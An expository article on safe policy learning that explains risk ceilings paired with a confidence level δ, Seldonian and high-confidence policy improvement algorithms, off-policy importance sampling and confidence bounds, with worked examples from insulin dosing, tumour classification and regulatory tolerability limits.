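# Risk Limits with a Required Confidence Level in Safe Policy Learning

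## Risk ceilings, estimated risk and confidence

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as how much insulin to inject before a meal or which advertisement to show a visitor. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy using records of what happened under earlier policies. Most of these methods aim for the best average result and do not guarantee any limit on harm. A smaller group lets the user set, before learning starts, a ceiling on a cost or risk and the probability with which the learned policy must stay within it. The risk cannot be measured exactly, so these methods rely on an estimate from data. The main examples are high-confidence policy improvement and Seldonian algorithms.

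Safety regulators have a related problem. A company that wants to run a hazardous plant must show them that the risk is tolerable, but it can only estimate that risk. A risk limit paired with a required confidence level may solve this problem, depending on exactly what the two numbers mean.

### Policies, episodes and costs

A policy assigns each situation either an action or a probability for each available action. An episode, also called a trajectory or history, is one complete run of a policy. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), the policy is a bolus calculator, which determines how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before eating. Each episode is one day in a detailed simulation of the person's metabolism.

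Each episode has a return, R, which measures how well the task went, and a cost, C, which measures the harm. In the usual definitions, given in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every step has a reward and a nonnegative cost, R is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and C is the sum of the costs. Both vary from one episode to the next even if the policy stays the same, because the world is partly random and the policy may be too. The risk of a policy is therefore the expected cost E[C], which is the mean cost over an unlimited number of episodes.

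The user decides what counts as cost. In the diabetes study it was a measure of low blood sugar over the day, with particularly large penalties for dangerously low values. Thomas and colleagues also mention a cruder cost, which is 1 if the harmful event occurred during the episode and 0 if it did not. The expected cost is then the probability of harm per episode, and a ceiling of 0.01 allows harm in one episode out of a hundred on average. To define this kind of cost, a doctor only has to be able to recognise a bad day in a blood sugar record, without knowing which settings of the calculator cause bad days.

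### The constrained learning problem

With these terms the learning problem fits on one line:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The learner should find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most d, the risk ceiling. This kind of decision problem, which counts costs separately from rewards, is called a constrained Markov decision process.

A risk ceiling lets the user state the acceptable level of harm directly, such as collisions in at most 1% of episodes. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs does not guarantee such a limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that loses 100 points for a collision. The penalty discourages collisions, but the learner may still accept them if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious policy collides in 0.5%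 of episodes and a fast one in 1.5%, and that the fast one earns 2 extra points per episode before penalties. The expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the fast policy comes out 1 point ahead despite exceeding the 1% limit. To prevent this, the user would have had to know beforehand how large to make the penalty.

One weakness of the ceiling is that it applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that should stay below a maximum temperature. The constraint keeps the expected cost of exceeding the maximum below a threshold over many episodes, but it does not prohibit any single excursion. The average is also the same for a harm of size 1 in every hundredth episode and a harm of size 10 in every thousandth, so a user who cares about the difference has to build it into the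 cost.

The ceiling can be based on an existing policy instead of a fixed number. The diabetes study used the expected cost of the treatment policy already in use, so a new policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user sets a floor under the expected return instead of a ceiling on a cost. This is the same constraint with the sign reversed, so the same reasoning applies.

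The same formula covers language models, where an episode is a single prompt with its response. Safe RLHF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting a model's answers to human preferences. It trains one scoring model for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, then maximises expected helpfulness while trying to keep the expected harmfulness score below a threshold. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint.

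### Meeting the ceiling on an estimate

The constraint applies to a policy's true expected cost. Thomas and colleagues describe the true expected return of a policy as "unknown and often unknowable", and the same goes for its expected cost. A learner has only the estimated risk, computed from a finite sample of episodes. The obvious shortcut is to accept any policy whose estimated risk is at or below d.

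If the risk ceiling is 1%, a policy with a true risk of 1.2% exceeds it by 20%. Suppose this policy is tested on 200 independent episodes and passes if its estimated risk is at or below 1%, which means two harmful events or fewer. It produces 2.4 events on average, but the count varies by chance. The binomial distribution gives a probability of about 9% for no events, 22% for one and 26% for two. The policy therefore has about a 57% chance of passing, even though its true risk is above the ceiling.

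The check also rejects some good policies. One with a true risk of 0.8%, which is within the limit, shows three or more events about 22% of the time and fails. The good policy therefore passes 78% of the time and the bad one 57%, so the result is only weak evidence of which one was tested.

More data helps, though slowly. With 2,000 episodes, the policy with a true risk of 1.2% still passes about 24% of the time. Learning makes it more likely that a policy that is too risky will pass, because it involves trying multiple policies. If an algorithm tries five policies that all have a true risk of 1.2%, each on its own 200 episodes, the chance that at least one passes is above 98%.

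In real applications, the episodes often come from the policy now in use rather than the new one, because running a bad new policy could be costly or dangerous. Estimating how one policy would perform from data that another produced is called off-policy evaluation, and its estimates tend to have high variance. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a simulator of advertising on a large company's website. Under a policy that chose at random between two classes of advertisement, visitors clicked in only about 0.38% of steps, so most episodes contained no click. The paper argues that in such a setting, performance estimates without a statement of confidence are not enough to justify deploying a new policy.

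### The upper confidence bound and δ

The remedy is to compare the ceiling with an upper confidence bound on the risk, which is more pessimistic than the estimate. This bound is computed from the data so that it is at or above the true risk in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repeated samples. The user chooses δ (delta), and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With δ = 0.05, if many people each drew a fresh sample and computed the bound, at least 95% of them would get a number at or above the true risk. The bound is one-sided because only underestimating the risk matters for the ceiling.

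For counts of harmful events, the upper bound is the highest risk at which a count no higher than the observed one still has probability δ. If 200 episodes contain no harmful event and δ = 0.05, the bound solves (1 − p)^200 = 0.05, which gives p = 1.49%. A policy with that risk would get through 200 episodes without harm one time in twenty, so we cannot rule out a risk of 1.49% at 95% confidence. The table gives the bounds for other counts, along with the probability of each count for the policy with a true risk of 1.2%.

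| Harmful events in 200 episodes | Estimated risk | Chance of this count if the true risk is 1.2% | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.49% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 21.7% | 2.35% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 26.2% | 3.11% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 21.0% | 3.83% |
| 4 or more | 2.0% or more | 22.1% | 4.52% or more |

A different rule accepts a policy only if its upper confidence bound is at or below the ceiling. A policy with a true risk above 1% can then pass only if the bound falls below that true risk, which happens in at most 5% of samples. So the 57% drops to 5% or less, and the same maximum applies to any policy whose true risk is over the ceiling.

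In this example it drops to zero, since even a clean record leaves the bound at 1.49%. Even a perfectly harmless policy would fail, because two hundred episodes are too few to show a risk below 1% with 95% confidence. Seldonian algorithms run this kind of check on data kept out of the search, and they return "No Solution Found" when the chosen policy fails. The existing policy then usually stays in place.

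Setting δ = 0 is not a practical option, because some chance of error has to remain. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) write in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that it is in general impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur when people use machine learning. The research group's plain-language account, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, adds that an algorithm that needed certainty could never act. The method therefore lets the user choose how large the chance of error may be.

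The ceiling and δ are easy to confuse, partly because both are probabilities when the cost is 0 or 1. The ceiling limits how often harm occurs once the policy is running, while δ limits how often the learning procedure returns a policy that is above the ceiling. A user can be strict about one and lax about the other. Someone most worried about frequent harm might reasonably choose a ceiling of 0.1% with δ = 0.2, and someone most worried about getting a policy above the ceiling might choose a ceiling of 5% with δ = 0.001. Methods outside the Seldonian line use a similar pair. In *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, the user sets a tolerance ε and a confidence 1 − δ. With that confidence, the probability of a scenario in which the policy violates a safety constraint, or earns less than a declared minimum, is at most ε.

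Thomas and colleagues, in the policy improvement paper, and Chittepu and colleagues call δ itself the "confidence level", so a "confidence level of 0.05" in those papers is what most statisticians would call 95% confidence. From here on, confidence level always means 1 − δ.

### Where the methods came from

This work began in 2015 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Adobe Research, partly with online advertising in mind. The off-policy evaluation paper supplied confidence bounds for a policy that nobody had yet run, and the policy improvement paper built a learning algorithm around such bounds. Thomas's (2015) dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presents high-confidence off-policy evaluation as a new problem. The 2017 preprint extended the approach from returns to any measure of undesirable behaviour the user can specify in a suitable form, and from reinforcement learning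 to machine learning in general. It also introduced the name Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. *Science* published the framework in 2019.

UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists later papers on environments that change over time, training data corrupted by an adversary, and machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues applied the framework to language models and tested it on three small ones with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares its own kind of guarantee with the Seldonian one and concludes that neither is strictly better.

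### The regulator's ceiling

The tolerability limit in safety regulation is an older version of the risk ceiling. It is the level of risk above which the regulator does not allow an activity, whatever its benefits. A classic British statement of the idea is *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of safety at work. In that report, tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the scheme to hazards in general. It puts the limit for risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public who bears the risk in the wider interest of society. Above the limit, the activity must change or stop unless there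 are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below the limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and notes that they rarely constrain industries in practice, because most industries do much better.

A fixed regulatory limit resembles E[C] ≤ d and raises the same difficulty. HSE describes comparing the "risk estimate derived from the risk assessment" with the limit, but an estimate can fall below a limit by luck, as it did for the policy with a true risk of 1.2%, or because someone chose favourable assumptions. Regulators therefore often want a conservative demonstration, in which the applicant shows that the risk stays under the limit even when the uncertainties are resolved against the applicant. An upper confidence bound does something similar for one uncertainty, the chance variation in a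 finite sample. A regulator may also doubt whether the sample resembles the conditions of real use, or whether the cost captures the harm that matters, so a ceiling with a confidence level may not fully express what a regulator means by a conservative demonstration.

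## What the guarantee says

An upper confidence bound is enough for testing one policy chosen in advance. A learning algorithm searches through many policies, so a Seldonian algorithm's guarantee has to cover the whole procedure, from the raw data to the returned policy.

### The Seldonian optimization problem

Thomas and colleagues write the task as a Seldonian optimization problem:

choose an algorithm a from the set A to maximise f(a), subject to Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for each constraint i = 1, …, n

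The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the entire data set, for example all the recorded days of insulin dosing rather than a single day.
- a is a learning algorithm, treated as a function that takes a data set and returns a policy. a(D) is the policy it returns when the data are D.
- θ is a particular policy, and Θ is the set of all policies the algorithm could return.
- f(a) measures how useful the algorithm is, for example by the expected return of the policies it produces.
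- g_i(θ) measures undesirable behaviour, on a scale where zero or less is acceptable. For a risk ceiling d, g(θ) is the expected cost of θ minus d.
- δ_i is the largest allowed probability that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks constraint i.

The data set D is the only source of randomness in the formula. For any particular policy, g(θ) is a fixed number, because the expected cost already averages over the variation between episodes. But the algorithm uses D to choose the policy, so different data can produce a different policy. Any random numbers the algorithm uses count as part of D.

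Suppose someone collected 1,000 complete data sets in the same way and ran the algorithm on each with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of the resulting policies would break the constraint. A real user has one data set and gets one policy, which either breaks the constraint or does not. The 95% refers to the reliability of the procedure, and it holds whatever distribution the data came from.

The formula maximises over algorithms because it describes the designer's goal of finding a good algorithm, whereas the usual formula in machine learning describes the algorithm's goal of finding a good policy. Finding the best algorithm is usually intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, even if it does poorly on f. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would qualify, because that answer counts as acceptable, but it should score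 poorly on f.

When there are several constraints, each holds with its own probability. With two constraints at δ = 0.05, the probability that both hold is guaranteed only to be at least 90%. With ten, the probability that all hold is guaranteed only to be at least 50%. A user who wants a joint guarantee can merge the constraints into one. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues suggest a single g that equals 0 if all the constraints hold and 1 otherwise.

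### Why the constraint is not on the policy itself

A simpler requirement would be that the policy θ is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, or Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, where S is the set of safe policies. In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues reject this version because nothing in it is random. If the ceiling is 1%, a policy with a true risk of 1.2% is safe with probability 0, and one with a true risk of 0.8% is safe with probability 1, regardless of what data are drawn. The requirement therefore amounts to choosing the best policy in S, which does not help a user who does not know which policies are in S.

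In Bayesian statistics, a probability can express a degree of belief, so a fixed but unknown risk can have a probability distribution. If a policy has run for 200 episodes without harm, a Bayesian who initially considered every risk between 0% and 100% equally likely would now believe there is an 87% probability that the policy's true risk is at most 1%. Most users want this kind of statement about the specific policy they have, but the Seldonian guarantee does not provide it.

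The answer depends on the starting belief, called the prior. Someone with a more favourable prior, equivalent to having already seen 98 more harmless episodes, would get 95% from the same data. If the requirement is 95%, the policy passes under this prior and fails under the original one. A company and its regulator could easily disagree like this. The expression does make sense to a Bayesian, so the better argument for the Seldonian version is that it needs no prior.

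Thomas and colleagues also consider a constraint on belief, B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ, where B measures how strongly the data support the claim that θ is safe. The algorithm may then return any policy whose safety the data support strongly enough. They object that the set of permitted policies now depends on random data, whereas a designer's goals should not be random. This seems mostly a matter of taste. Their much more serious objection is that the algorithm can return unsafe policies with high probability, because any of the unsafe policies may look safe by chance.

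Suppose each unsafe policy passes the check with probability at most δ. Boole's inequality states that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With |Θ| policies to choose from, it therefore guarantees only that the chance of some unsafe policy passing is at most min{1, δ|Θ|}.

The 95% upper confidence bound on a policy's risk drops below 1% after 299 episodes without harm. A policy with a true risk of 1.2% has a 2.7% chance of completing 299 episodes without harm, which is within the 5% allowed. If an algorithm checks 100 such policies, each on its own 299 episodes, and returns one that passes, there is about a 94% chance that at least one passes and the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, even though each check is sound. For a neural network, which has a practically unlimited number of possible settings, the limit δ|Θ| is far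 above 1 and therefore useless.

This argument does not apply directly to a Bayesian posterior. If the true risks were distributed as the prior assumes, the 5% limit would hold on average no matter how the algorithm chose among the policies that pass. In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues suggest defining B without a prior, either as the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the policy is safe, or as 1 minus the probability of the data if it is unsafe.

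That average can hide a high failure rate in particular cases. A Bayesian who judged each of the 100 policies separately, with a uniform prior over its risk, would accept the same clean records and also fail 94% of the time. A better Bayesian model would treat the policies as related. Together they would produce about 360 harmful events, so one clean record would look like luck. The Bayesian's protection then depends on choosing a good model, while a Seldonian algorithm has to meet its limit in this case too.

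The Seldonian version avoids the problem by placing the constraint on a(D), the policy the search returns. The designer can meet it by testing only one candidate on separate data, or by making the check on each candidate stricter. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter check for robots that must work with unfamiliar teammates, for instance without colliding in a warehouse. It tests each of ℓ candidate policies at δ/ℓ instead of δ. In the example with 100 policies, each candidate would need 757 harmless episodes instead of 299.

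The notation in this literature is sometimes imprecise. Zorzi and colleagues write their constraint as Pr(g_j(P) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_j, where P is a policy. Read literally, this probability can only be 0 or 1, because g_j(P) is deterministic. They also describe g_j as a measure of undesirable behaviour, so the inner inequality should be g_j(P) ≤ 0. They divide δ among the candidates, which shows that they intend the Seldonian guarantee.

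### A probability inside a probability

When the ceiling applies to a probability of harm, the requirement contains one probability inside another. The supplement to the *Science* paper gives the example of a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant, where the harm is a false negative (calling a malignant tumour benign). The user defines g so that a network is acceptable only if its probability of a false negative is at most 0.1%. The algorithm must then return an acceptable network with probability at least 1 − δ.

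Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each collect their own training data from the same population and run the algorithm with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them will get a network whose false-negative rate is above 0.1%. The networks at the other hospitals may still miss up to one malignant tumour in a thousand.

| | Risk ceiling | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the example | 0.1% | 5% |
| What varies | The tumour | The training data |
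| What the number describes | One trained network | The algorithm that trains networks |
| How one could check it | Run the network on many tumours | Run the algorithm on many data sets |

The risk limit and the confidence level do not combine into a single probability of harm. The guarantee limits how many hospitals get an unacceptable network, but not how bad those networks are. A network that misses 0.11% of malignant tumours and one that misses 30% each count as one failure.

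Some descriptions blur the two probabilities. In the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues write that δ "limits the admissible probability of undesirable behavior". Undesirable behaviour here means returning a policy with g above zero, though a reader could take it to mean a harmful event. In the diabetes study, undesirable behaviour is changing the treatment so that low blood sugar becomes more prevalent, and a single day of low blood sugar does not count. *Conformal Policy Control* gives "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" as an example of a user-specified constraint. That 5% is a limit on the probability of harm, and the user would still have to choose δ.

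A chance constraint, an older tool from operations research, has almost the same formula, Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. It limits the probability that a given solution θ causes harm in a random future situation W. Here δ is the risk ceiling, and the formula doesn't involve training data. Most solution methods assume that the user knows the distribution of W.

*SMC-ES* uses separate symbols for the two probabilities, and the tolerance ε is the risk limit. This tolerance relaxes the original problem of finding a policy that is safe in every scenario, because for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty, no algorithm can always decide whether such a policy exists.

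### Absolute and relative ceilings

A risk limit is absolute when its ceiling is a fixed number. Chittepu and colleagues use this form for language models, in which the user sets a tolerance τ for the expected harmfulness score.

A tolerance of 0 on the harmfulness score does not correspond to any particular frequency of harmful responses, unlike a ceiling of one missed tumour in a thousand. The scores come from a model trained on judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. The training formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the judgements equally well.

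The diabetes work used a limit relative to the present policy instead:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ0] − E[r′(H) | θ]

Here θ0 is the present policy, H is an episode, and r′(H) is a score that is lower for worse episodes, so −r′(H) is the cost. The formula equals the expected cost of the new policy minus that of the present one, so it is zero or less when the new policy is no worse. Since both expected costs are unknown, the algorithm has to allow for error in both estimates.

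In the simulation, the present policy was a range of settings from which the calculator drew at random each day. One setting is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. For a meal with 85 grams of carbohydrate, a setting of 10 gives 8.5 units of insulin, and a setting of 8.5 gives 10 units. The physician's range went from 8.5 to 11. For this simulated patient, values around 10 worked well, but values around 8.5 often caused low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the starting range contained dangerous policies. The new policy only had to do at least as well as the average over that range.

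This was a sensible choice for the purpose, because the patient needs insulin in any case, no treatment can rule out low blood sugar entirely, and a doctor may not know what absolute level is achievable for a particular person. A relative limit is much less suitable for showing that a risk is tolerable. Suppose a doctor considers dangerously low blood sugar on more than 1% of days intolerable. The table applies both kinds of limit to some invented policies.

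| Days with harm, present policy | Days with harm, new policy | Limit relative to the present policy | Absolute limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 6% | 0.8% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

Replacing a policy that causes harm on 6% of days with one that causes it on 5% satisfies the relative limit, although the new risk is five times what the doctor would tolerate. A smaller δ does not prevent this, because the new policy is better than the old one and, with enough data, an algorithm can certify it at 95% confidence or at 99.9%. HSE's tolerability limits are absolute, so a small improvement is not enough for an operator whose risk exceeds them.

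A relative limit can also let errors build up. Suppose a user updates the policy ten times at δ = 0.05, and each new policy becomes the baseline for the next. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one update increased the risk can be as high as 40%. Later updates are then judged against the higher risk. The user can avoid this by always comparing with the original policy, or by adding an absolute ceiling on risk.

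### What the user still has to supply

Thomas and colleagues say the framework shifts the burden of ensuring good behaviour from the user of an algorithm to its designer. The user may be a doctor who knows a lot about diabetes but little about statistics. With ordinary methods, the doctor would have to turn a limit on harm into a penalty and choose a suitable weight for it.

The supplement illustrates how difficult that is with simulated job applicants. A linear regression predicts each applicant's aptitude from the quality of their résumé. Thomas and colleagues measure discrimination as the gap between two groups in average prediction error. Most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3, and ordinary regression produces a gap of 0.67, which remains even with an infinite sample. Reducing the average gap to 0.1 requires a penalty weight of about 4.9. Half that weight leaves too much discrimination,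 and twice that weight makes the predictions less accurate than necessary. Thomas and colleagues could find this weight because they could simulate the population repeatedly, but a real user has only one data set. On a small data set, even a large weight can produce a model that discriminates substantially.

The user of a Seldonian algorithm would enter 0.1 directly, in the units of the prediction errors. The designer then has to ensure that the constraint holds for every measure of harm the algorithm accepts, without knowing the population, and has to give the user a practical way to enter the measure. For the diabetes algorithm, the measure is a formula that scores one day's blood sugar record.

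This arrangement makes the user depend on the designer's mathematics. The supplement warns that an algorithm with only an approximate guarantee could rest on badly wrong assumptions without the user knowing. It asks designers to state their assumptions clearly.

The user still has to supply the measure of harm, the ceiling and δ. The measure is easy to get wrong. In the diabetes study, each minute with blood sugar below 108 mg/dL adds a penalty proportional to the square of the shortfall, although the supplement elsewhere defines hypoglycaemia as 70 mg/dL or less. A minute at 54 mg/dL adds nine times the penalty of a minute at 90 mg/dL, so a policy that removes eight hours at 90 could add 53 minutes at 54 without increasing the day's total. That policy would satisfy the constraint, but few doctors would agree that it is no worse. Thomas and colleagues offer the measure as an illustration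 and also try others. They state that the framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

The ceiling and δ are value judgements, so more data cannot settle them. The diabetes study set δ at 0.05 because safety was critical, but the same reason would also support 0.01 or 0.001. With a relative limit, the user does not have to choose a ceiling but must accept the current policy's risk as the standard.

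## How the algorithms meet the guarantee

Most learning algorithms use all their data to choose a policy. A Seldonian algorithm sets most of the data aside and uses it only to check the choice. The *Science* paper by Thomas and colleagues describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Split the data into a search set and a held-out set. The usual split puts 20% of the episodes in the search set and 80% in the held-out set.
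2. Pick a single candidate policy, using only the search set.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's risk, once, from the held-out set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below the ceiling. Otherwise answer No Solution Found.

The last two steps make up the safety test.

### Choosing a candidate

The guarantee does not depend on how the algorithm picks the candidate. The algorithm could use any learning method, or even guess, and an unsafe candidate would still fail the safety test with probability at least 1 − δ. A poor choice only makes the algorithm more likely to return No Solution Found.

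A learner that maximised only the estimated return would often choose badly, because the most rewarding policy may have a risk that is close to the ceiling or hard to estimate. In the policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues therefore have the search algorithm predict, for each policy it evaluates, the bound that the safety test will compute from the held-out data. If the predicted bound meets the user's limit, the policy's score is its estimated return. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound, which steers the search towards policies that come closer to passing the test.

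The prediction has to account for the size of the held-out set. Suppose a candidate causes one harmful event in 250 search episodes, and 1,000 episodes are held out. The 95% upper bound from the 250 episodes is about 1.9%, above a ceiling of 1%. But at the same rate, the held-out set would contain four events, which gives a bound of 0.91%, so the algorithm should predict that this candidate will pass.

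Such predictions tend to be too optimistic, especially when there are few episodes, because the search picks the policy that looks best on the search set, partly through luck that will not repeat on the held-out set. One remedy in the policy improvement paper is to mix the new policy with the initial one. With a mixing weight of 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 can end up with a probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm sets the mixing weight by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on one part of the search set and scoring the result on the rest. The regression algorithm in the *Science* paper has a simpler remedy, which is to deliberately over-predict the bound so that the candidate has some margin.

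### Why the error is at most δ

The proof is short, and Thomas gives a version in his dissertation. Let r be the candidate's true risk, d the ceiling and U the upper confidence bound from the held-out set.

- Once the search set is fixed, the candidate is fixed, and so is r. The held-out episodes are still random, and they had no influence on the choice.
- If r ≤ d, the algorithm cannot make an error, whether it returns the candidate or not.
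- If r > d, the algorithm makes an error only when U ≤ d, which means that U is below r. By the definition of an upper confidence bound, this happens with probability at most δ.
- The probability of an error is therefore at most δ for every possible search set, so it is also at most δ on average over all search sets.

The argument fails if the algorithm uses the same episodes to search for a policy and to test it. The bound is valid for a policy fixed in advance, but a policy chosen for doing well on the test episodes is more likely to have a bound that is too low. In preliminary experiments, Thomas tried the procedure without splitting the episodes and found error rates that were much too high.

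Testing just two policies can raise the chance of an error above δ. Suppose that δ is 5%, that both policies exceed the risk ceiling, that each passes the test with probability 5%, and that the algorithm returns one that passes, if there is one. The chance of an error is still 5% if the two always pass on the same data sets, but it is 9.75% if they pass independently and 10%, or 2δ, if they never pass on the same data set. This worst case can arise when the policies do well in opposite conditions, so that a sample that makes one look better than it is makes the other look worse.

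Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and the usual solution is to make every test stricter. Thomas points out that a scientist who wants to know which symptoms a drug reduces must do this, because each symptom needs its own test. A learning algorithm needs only one policy, so it can avoid the problem by testing just one.

The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the times when it returns nothing. Thomas illustrates this with a useless algorithm that answers No Solution Found 95% of the time and otherwise returns some policy. If the user asks for a return that no policy can reach, every policy this algorithm returns falls short, but the algorithm still satisfies the definition with δ = 0.05. The guarantee therefore does not mean that 95% of the policies a Seldonian algorithm returns are within the limit.

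### Evaluating a policy that nobody has run

The safety test needs a bound on the candidate's risk. If the held-out episodes come from the candidate itself, for instance from a simulator or a supervised trial, the algorithm can average their costs directly. Statisticians call such data on-policy. More often the episodes come from the old policy, and the algorithm has to reweight them, a technique known as importance sampling. Each episode gets a weight:

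w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

Here s₁ is the situation at the first step, a₁ is the action the old policy took, π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that a policy π takes that action in that situation, and T is the number of steps. The algorithm multiplies each episode's cost by its weight and averages the results. It needs no model of how the world responds to each action, because the response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out.

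For example, an episode might have two steps, with a choice between a high and a low dose at each. The old policy picks the high dose 25% of the time and the new one 75% of the time. Each high dose therefore multiplies the weight by 3, and each low dose multiplies it by 1/3.

| Doses in the episode | Probability under the old policy | Probability under the new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two high | 1/16 | 9/16 | 9 |
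| One high, one low | 6/16 | 6/16 | 1 |
| Two low | 9/16 | 1/16 | 1/9 |

Suppose episodes with two high doses cause harm 8% of the time and other episodes never do. The old policy then has a risk of 0.5% and the new one a risk of 4.5%. Among 1,000 episodes from the old policy, about five are harmful, and each of them has a weight of 9. The weighted average is 45/1,000, or 4.5%, which is the new policy's risk, estimated without running it.

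The weights become extreme over longer episodes because the factors multiply. With ten steps instead of two, an episode with only high doses has a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The old policy produces this about once in a million episodes, while the new one produces it 5.6% of the time. More than half of the old policy's episodes have a weight of 1/729 or less. The average weight is still exactly 1, so a few enormous weights balance many tiny ones, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. In a small navigation task in Thomas's dissertation, over 70% of 500,000 weighted returns fell into the first bar of the histogram.

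A sample of ordinary size usually misses the enormous weights, so the estimate is usually too low. This error is safe for a floor under the return, because it makes the test harder to pass, but dangerous for a ceiling on a cost, because it makes the test easier to pass. The danger is clearest for an action that the old policy never takes, since no episode contains it and the weighted costs omit any harm it causes.

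For upper bounds, Thomas recommends reversing the scale before applying the weights. If the cost C lies between 0 and b, the algorithm weights b − C, computes a lower bound on the average and subtracts that bound from b. An action the old policy never tried then counts as if it caused the maximum cost. This protection makes the estimate of a rare harm less precise. With 1,000 episodes in the two-step example, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points for the weighted costs and 6.4 points on the reversed scale, and both are far too large to test a ceiling of 1%.

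The user can also set the risk limit relative to the present policy's risk. Each episode recorded under the present policy then gives an estimate of the difference in risk, wC − C, and a single bound on the average of these estimates accounts for the error in estimating both risks.

Another estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. It varies much less from sample to sample, but it is biased. Thomas and colleagues use it to predict returns during the search, where bias cannot affect the guarantee, but not in their exact safety test.

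### The bounds and their assumptions

How much evidence a candidate needs depends on the bound. All the bounds below assume that the held-out episodes are independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will run. In the formulas, n is the number of held-out episodes, m is their average cost, and every cost lies between 0 and b.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound:

U = m + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

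Hoeffding's inequality uses no information about the distribution of the costs except their range, so it has to allow for the worst distribution within that range. With b = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes, it adds 3.9 percentage points to the estimate. With importance weights of up to 59,049, it would add more than 2,000, although the risk itself cannot exceed 1.

Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance, V:

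U = m + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The range b now appears only in the last term, which falls to about a quarter when the amount of data quadruples, while Hoeffding's extra term only halves. For rare harms the variance is small, so this bound is often much tighter than Hoeffding's, but it is still useless when the range is 59,049.

To deal with such ranges, Thomas and colleagues introduced a truncated version in the off-policy evaluation paper that cuts every weighted return above a threshold c down to c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated returns is also a lower bound on the real ones, and c replaces b in the formula. A high threshold brings back the large range, while a low one discards real return. The algorithm has to choose c on separate data, for the same reason it has to choose the candidate that way. In the policy improvement paper,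 it uses one twentieth of the sample for this. Truncation works only for lower bounds on returns. Cutting down large costs would hide the worst episodes, so a user with a cost ceiling has to reverse the scale first.

Student's t-test makes a stronger assumption, namely that the average cost has a normal distribution:

U = m + t √(V/n)

For δ = 0.05 and a large sample, t is about 1.65. The assumption becomes more accurate as the sample grows, but it is rarely exactly true. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap instead estimates the distribution from the data. It draws 2,000 samples with replacement from the recorded episodes, measures how much their averages vary, and corrects for bias and skew. It assumes that the real average varies in the same way as the resampled ones. An algorithm using either bound is only quasi-Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues defend these bounds on the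 grounds that medical researchers also rely on them.

In the policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues tested 95% lower bounds on artificial data with occasional large values. The truncated bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials. The error rate for Student's t was below 5% and approached 5% as the sample grew, while the rate for BCa stayed close to 5% throughout.

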